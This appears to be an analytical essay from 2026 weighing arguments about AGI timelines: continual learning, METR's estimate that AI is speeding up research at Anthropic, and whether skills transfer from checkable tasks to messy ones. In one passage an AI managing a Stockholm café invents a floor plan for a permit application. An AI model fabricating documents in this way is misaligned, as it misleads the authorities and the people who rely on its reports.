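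He expects a long wait because he thinks AGI depends on significant ideas about intelligence, comparable to gradient descent or search. Some of these ideas have to come before others, so adding researchers barely speeds up their discovery. He also warns against thinking that one more feature will be enough. For example, AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, but a child's play involves many more ways of learning. In July 2023 he gave AGI a 3–10% chance in the next 10 to 15 years and a 40–45% chance in the 45 years after that, with a median of about 2075. He called these figures very rough because he had almost no idea how much more understanding was needed.

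In later comments on the post, Benson-Tilsen said he still held this view but rejected extreme confidence on either side. He thought a median of 2029 was overconfident without decisive evidence, and that a probability below 0.05% by 2029 was also overconfident. In his dialogue with Abram Demski, *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, he argues only that AGI is not extremely likely within ten years.

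Steven Byrnes expects general capability to come from AI that learns as the brain does. In 2025 he argued that the human cortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has worked out yet, and that language models will never make up for lacking it. He guessed that once the algorithm is discovered, getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years of research and no more than two calendar years. Other researchers replied that early versions would probably work badly and that developers would combine them with language models, which would make the change more gradual.

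Byrnes therefore shares the doubts about current methods but, unlike many people, does not find them reassuring. If he is right, benchmark results are little help in predicting when general capability will arrive, whether they improve steadily or stall.

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most language models lack this ability and begin each new conversation with no memory of the last one. In March 2026, Byrnes also argued in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* that storing more notes would not solve the problem. He imagines training a model on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. He predicts that the model could not build on the ideas in them.

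His reason is that a transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers before it outputs each token. Concepts in linear algebra build on one another, so eigenvectors make sense only to someone who already understands matrices. A student's brain changes over weeks of study, so the early concepts are in place when the later ones come up. The model's parameters stay the same, so it has to process all the concepts again for every token.

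One commenter replied that a model can write down its conclusions and read them back, which carries information from its last layer to its first, and that training might teach it to write explanations it can absorb quickly. Byrnes answered that such notes are just more textbook. The notes that GPT-6 Astra wrote in the ARC-AGI-3 games support the commenter to some extent, since the model did work from its own account of unfamiliar rules. But those rules took minutes to learn and involved familiar ideas such as keys and walls. Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, and Byrnes says his argument does not rule out language models scaling to superintelligence.

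In a March 2025 forum post that he called a bear case, Thane Ruthenis argued that the known ways of improving language models would not lead to AGI. But he thought that only a few insights were missing and guessed that AGI was 5 to 15 years away.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also considers continual learning the main obstacle, but he focuses on ordinary work. A new employee makes mistakes, learns what the employer wants and becomes much more useful within months, whereas a model soon stops improving. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin (2026) quotes Patel as saying that models become more impressive as fast as optimists predict, but "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict".

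All four people have a low p, but their dates differ by decades because they disagree about b. The third premise, that current systems lack good enough abstractions, does not settle that disagreement.

### Useful agents without the missing ingredient

In the autumn of 2025, many people in the industry thought that AI agents could not do significant jobs until somebody solved continual learning or made some other major change to their design. Then Claude Opus 4.5 came out, and by December tens of thousands of programmers were reporting that they could hand over substantial projects to it, according to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, which Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in July. As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had made any progress on continual learning or the other supposed obstacles.

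His explanation is that larger models and more reinforcement learning made mistakes rarer at each step. In a 100-step task, cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.2% raises the chance of a flawless run from 37% to 82%. An agent can therefore go from nearly useless to useful without gaining any new kind of ability.

Models were able to do many software projects without an ability that human workers rely on. This is good evidence against the common inference that models can't do a job until they have such an ability. We should therefore be more cautious about similar claims for other jobs, and raise p a little.

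This evidence alone doesn't justify raising p much. Software suits an agent without continual learning unusually well, because the project's files record most of what earlier work achieved and automatic tests reveal many mistakes. Other jobs may depend on unwritten knowledge, such as a manager's knowledge of which supplier is unreliable. Patel could also accept all of Wiblin's account and still hold that a system needs continual learning to do nearly any intellectual job.

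### How long a new idea might take

Scott Alexander's reply grants the sceptics their low p. In May 2026 he argued in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on his site Astral Codex Ten, that AGI might still be close even if it needs an idea as important as the transformer. He relied on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb which suggests that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If the field has gone t years since its last idea of a given importance, a formula that fits his figures is

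chance of another within s years = s / (t + s)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the formula gives a 25% chance of an equally important idea within three years, 36% within five and 50% within nine. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a 24% chance of something equally important within five years. Both five-year figures are higher than the 0.2 for b in the first two rows of the illustration.

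Developers would still have to turn the discovery into a working system. Alexander thinks this would be quick. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the large data centres now exist.

A rule that uses only the age of the last important idea is a weak basis for a forecast, mainly because the next important idea may not be the missing one, or may be only one of several. The rule does show that "we need a new paradigm" doesn't imply a long wait. Benson-Tilsen suggests modelling the wait with Erlang distributions, which describe how long it takes for a given number of random events to occur. Suppose that ideas of the right kind arrive at random, once every nine years on average. The chance of getting enough of them within five years is 43% if one is missing, 11% if two are missing and 2% if three are. Nobody knows how many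 are missing, so a wide range of values for b is reasonable.

Alexander also argues that companies have little reason to pursue new paradigms while scaling still works. If it stopped working, he expects they would try the proposals they already have, and that after a few months progress would resume where it left off. A reader objected in a comment on Astral Codex Ten that continual learning requires an architecture that modern language models don't have. If so, progress might have to restart from a lower level. Still, a new kind of system could use the same chips and much of the same data, so researchers would not have to repeat the whole history of the field.

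The forum post *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* argues that expecting the trend to break is no longer the cautious default, although it accepts that long timelines remain possible. Todd (2026) supports this in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which compares forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd also underestimated progress. These results are a reason to distrust forecasts of an imminent slowdown, but less of a reason to be confident about when somebody will discover a missing idea.

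### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI speeds up AI research, b could rise quickly. The best public evidence comes from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, whose staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the results on an index METR used to combine many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

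The result depends on the method. Other reasonable analyses give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR acknowledges in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

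Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. If so, AI alone multiplies the pace of progress by 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. The same calculation gives about 1.3 if it starts from the 1.4 for all developers. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

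In July, Wiblin interpreted a jump in Anthropic's scores that spring as a one-off gain from training an unusually large model, because progress then seemed to return to its old rate. METR's later estimate makes that explanation less likely, although the estimate covers a period that includes the jump.

The estimate raises a more clearly than it raises b. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, which Anthropic achieved by improving the kind of model it already had. Finding a new idea about learning may be a different kind of work, and a large speed-up elsewhere can leave that work no faster, as an example from Benson-Tilsen's comments shows. If half of a research project's time goes to work that AI can't do, and AI makes the other half 50 times as fast, the project takes 0.01 + 0.5 = 0.51 of the original time, so research goes about twice as fast. Making the AI's half ten times faster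 again reduces the total only to 0.501.

In this simple model, a speed-up of 1.7 could come entirely from the half that AI can do, so METR's figure does not show that AI helps with the hardest part of research. But the two halves are not independent, because researchers often find new ideas by trying many things, and an assistant that runs experiments quickly lets them try more. Byrnes expects language models to help no more fundamentally than earlier software tools did. That seems too pessimistic given the mathematical proofs of 2026, for which people chose the problems but AI systems supplied the main ideas. Some increase in b is reasonable, but nobody has shown that it should be as large as the one in the illustration.

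### How forecasts moved in 2026

Forecasts for "AGI" can differ by decades simply because they use the term for different things. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people within about 23 years. For every occupation, the forecast was about 92 years, even though an occupation is just a collection of tasks. In a March 2025 survey, most experts doubted that scaling would yield AGI, but that survey included no date. Both surveys predate the results of 2026.

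During 2025, the date for strong AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from July 2031 to November 2033, according to Wiblin's January episode. The question's criteria include a long conversation test and physical skills such as assembling a model car, so the date depends partly on robotics.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, publishes regular updates with precise milestones:

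| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and can automate all white-collar work |

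The last of these is the closest to general capability, but it is more demanding because it requires beating the best people instead of matching ordinary ones.

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as their scenario predicted. They later revised this estimate to about 75%. Even so, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April.

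Between January and July, Wiblin's own forecasts shifted to dates about a year earlier. By July, he found full automation of AI research imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028, but he still saw a real chance that it would take until the mid-2030s. One reason was that by about 2030, the AI industry will already use such a large share of the world's chips that it can no longer grow by taking chips from other industries. If general capability has not arrived by then, progress may slow.

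In August the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts slightly and changed its methods. It had relied on METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that nobody knows which task length would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite length would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

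METR's report on Anthropic led to a much larger change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a superhuman AI researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029.

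They used several methods, most of which point to dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. One extends the recent rate of progress in a straight line, and another uses the share of research tasks that Anthropic says it has automated. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because many of the methods rely on the same few sources, chiefly METR's report and figures from Anthropic. If the true acceleration at Anthropic is closer to 1.3 than to 1.9, much of the reason for the change no longer holds.

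The group acknowledges that it was surprised. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive model had assigned a probability of under 4% to an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. To their credit, the forecasters changed their minds quickly when the evidence went against them. But a model that was so wrong about the present may also be wrong about the next year, in either direction.

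### From checkable tasks to messy ones

All the simple extrapolations depend on whether progress on tasks that a computer can check carries over to tasks that it can't. Developers can grade attempts at mathematics and programming automatically during training, but nobody can grade a café owner's decisions that way, because the results may take months to appear, and even then it may be unclear whether a decision was right.

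Theory gives little guidance on whether ability in mathematics transfers to running a café, because its bounds assume that the two kinds of task have something in common. We need experiments to find out whether they have enough in common.

Wiblin's January episode reports that improvements in reasoning did not spread widely to other tasks in 2025. Models that had become much better at mathematics and coding did not suddenly become able to book a flight or organise an event. People had some reason to expect broader gains, because training models to follow instructions had carried over to nearly everything users asked for. A senior employee of an AI company told Wiblin that the experience with reasoning had lengthened their timelines. Wiblin thought that if agents improved in 2026, it would be because Anthropic had trained them directly on agentic tasks. If that is right, their later success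 is not evidence that reasoning gains spread to other tasks.

By July, Wiblin could compare results from several tests that resemble real work to different degrees:

| Test | Result by July 2026 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval: clearly specified tasks from 44 professions | Graders preferred a person's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time | In September 2025 the best models beat people about 40% of the time |
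| Vending-Bench 2: running a simulated vending machine | About $10,000 earned | About $1,000 a year earlier; the designers think a good human player could earn over $60,000 |
| AA-Briefcase: a month of office work with thousands of disorganised files | Fable completed everything in about 3% of tasks | No human figure |
| A real café in Stockholm with an AI manager | The bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months | Many new cafés with human owners also fail |

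The models did best on the most clearly specified tasks. The GDPval result should be treated with some caution because AI systems graded the recent answers, while people graded the 2025 answers. The café's manager obtained electricity and broadband and hired two baristas, but it also invented a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them. Wiblin described the overall change as "from catastrophic failure to mere failure". In November, Epoch AI tested six models on its own work, and all six still fell short of its standard for employees.

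These results show that models are improving at messy work, but not whether the gap between messy and checkable work is shrinking, because a tenfold increase in vending profits and a higher mathematics score have no common scale. The results also can't show how much of the improvement is spillover from training on checkable tasks, since developers may have trained the models on similar messy work. A direct test would be to give one of two copies of a model much more training on checkable tasks only, then compare the copies on messy tasks. AI companies may well have done this, but Wiblin knew of no published results.

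If spillover turns out to be weak, p falls, but not to zero, because developers could still train models directly on messy work, with people or other models as graders. This would be slower and more expensive, and grading mistakes would limit how much the models could learn.

### Whether automating AI research needs far transfer

Far transfer means applying knowledge from one field to a very different one. General capability seems to require a lot of it, but automating AI research may not. If it doesn't, AI systems with poor abstractions could still help build better systems.

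The commenter who disagreed with Byrnes about notes also argued that AI researchers already have well-developed concepts from statistics, computer science and engineering, and that many possible improvements require little new understanding. On this view, a system could automate most of the research without doing anything comparable to inventing linear algebra. Benson-Tilsen thinks this leaves out the important question, which is whether AI can give ever-increasing help with every aspect of research, including the slow work of coming up with really new ideas.

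According to Wiblin's July episode, Anthropic selected cases in which its researchers had later decided that they had taken a wrong direction, and asked Claude Mythos what to do instead. AI systems judged the model's suggestion better than the researchers' choice 64% of the time. In cases where the researchers thought they had chosen well, the model did better only 20% of the time. The first group of cases favoured the model because the human choice was already known to be poor, so the 20% figure is better evidence of whether a model could replace a good researcher. It suggests that Mythos could not, though it could sometimes improve on a good decision.

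That experiment is about choosing directions within a familiar field, so it doesn't show whether a model can invent a new approach to learning. METR's estimate doesn't show this either, because Anthropic's researchers were still involved in the work.

Even complete automation might not speed up progress much, because experiments need computing power and an unlimited supply of AI researchers would have to share the same chips. Wiblin notes that Anthropic's research staff grew from tens to thousands without a radical acceleration. He thinks that replacing the staff with AI might merely double the pace of progress, or might increase it twentyfold. The difference greatly affects b. Five years would contain ten years' worth of progress at the lower rate, which might be enough to find one missing idea but not three, and a century's worth at the higher rate.

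### Results that should change people's minds

Benson-Tilsen has named three results that would count against his view. One is insightful science that AI does on its own. Another is an AI system that invents, on its own, many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as those people invent. The proofs of 2026 don't meet this second criterion, since the ones that experts can follow use existing concepts. But they bring AI closer to meeting it than when he wrote, and he has since said that some partial formation of concepts seems plausible.

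The remaining criterion is a system that performs like the language models of the time with 300 times less training data. For a model like Qwen3, that would mean about 120 billion tokens, roughly a thousand times what a child hears, so a system could meet the criterion without learning as efficiently as a human. Benson-Tilsen would not count a small model that had learned from a larger one's internal activity, because the larger model would already have used the data.

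Byrnes should change his mind if a model trained on text without any linear algebra could learn the subject from textbooks and then extend it. This experiment would be expensive because it requires training a large model from scratch on carefully filtered text. A cheaper version could test an existing model on a small field of mathematics that emerged after its training ended. Patel should change his mind if an agent became steadily better at a particular job over several months, as a new employee does, without its developers retraining it.

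People who expect general capability soon should also say what would change their minds. The AI Futures Project's November forecast is fairly easy to test. It will have been badly wrong if there is no superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028 and nobody has deliberately slowed development. An earlier warning sign would be progress at Anthropic returning to its old rate even as AI does a growing share of the research there. That would suggest that the remaining human work, or the supply of chips, is limiting progress.

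Wiblin would count an AI-managed shop or café that made a profit in competition with human-managed ones as strong evidence that general capability is close. By the same reasoning, a year or two of rising scores in mathematics and coding with little improvement in such businesses should lower p. Alexander's argument would be seriously weakened if scaling stopped working and companies still had no replacement two years later, because he expects the search to take only a few months. A shorter pause would be weak evidence of a long wait, because it would lower p much more than b.
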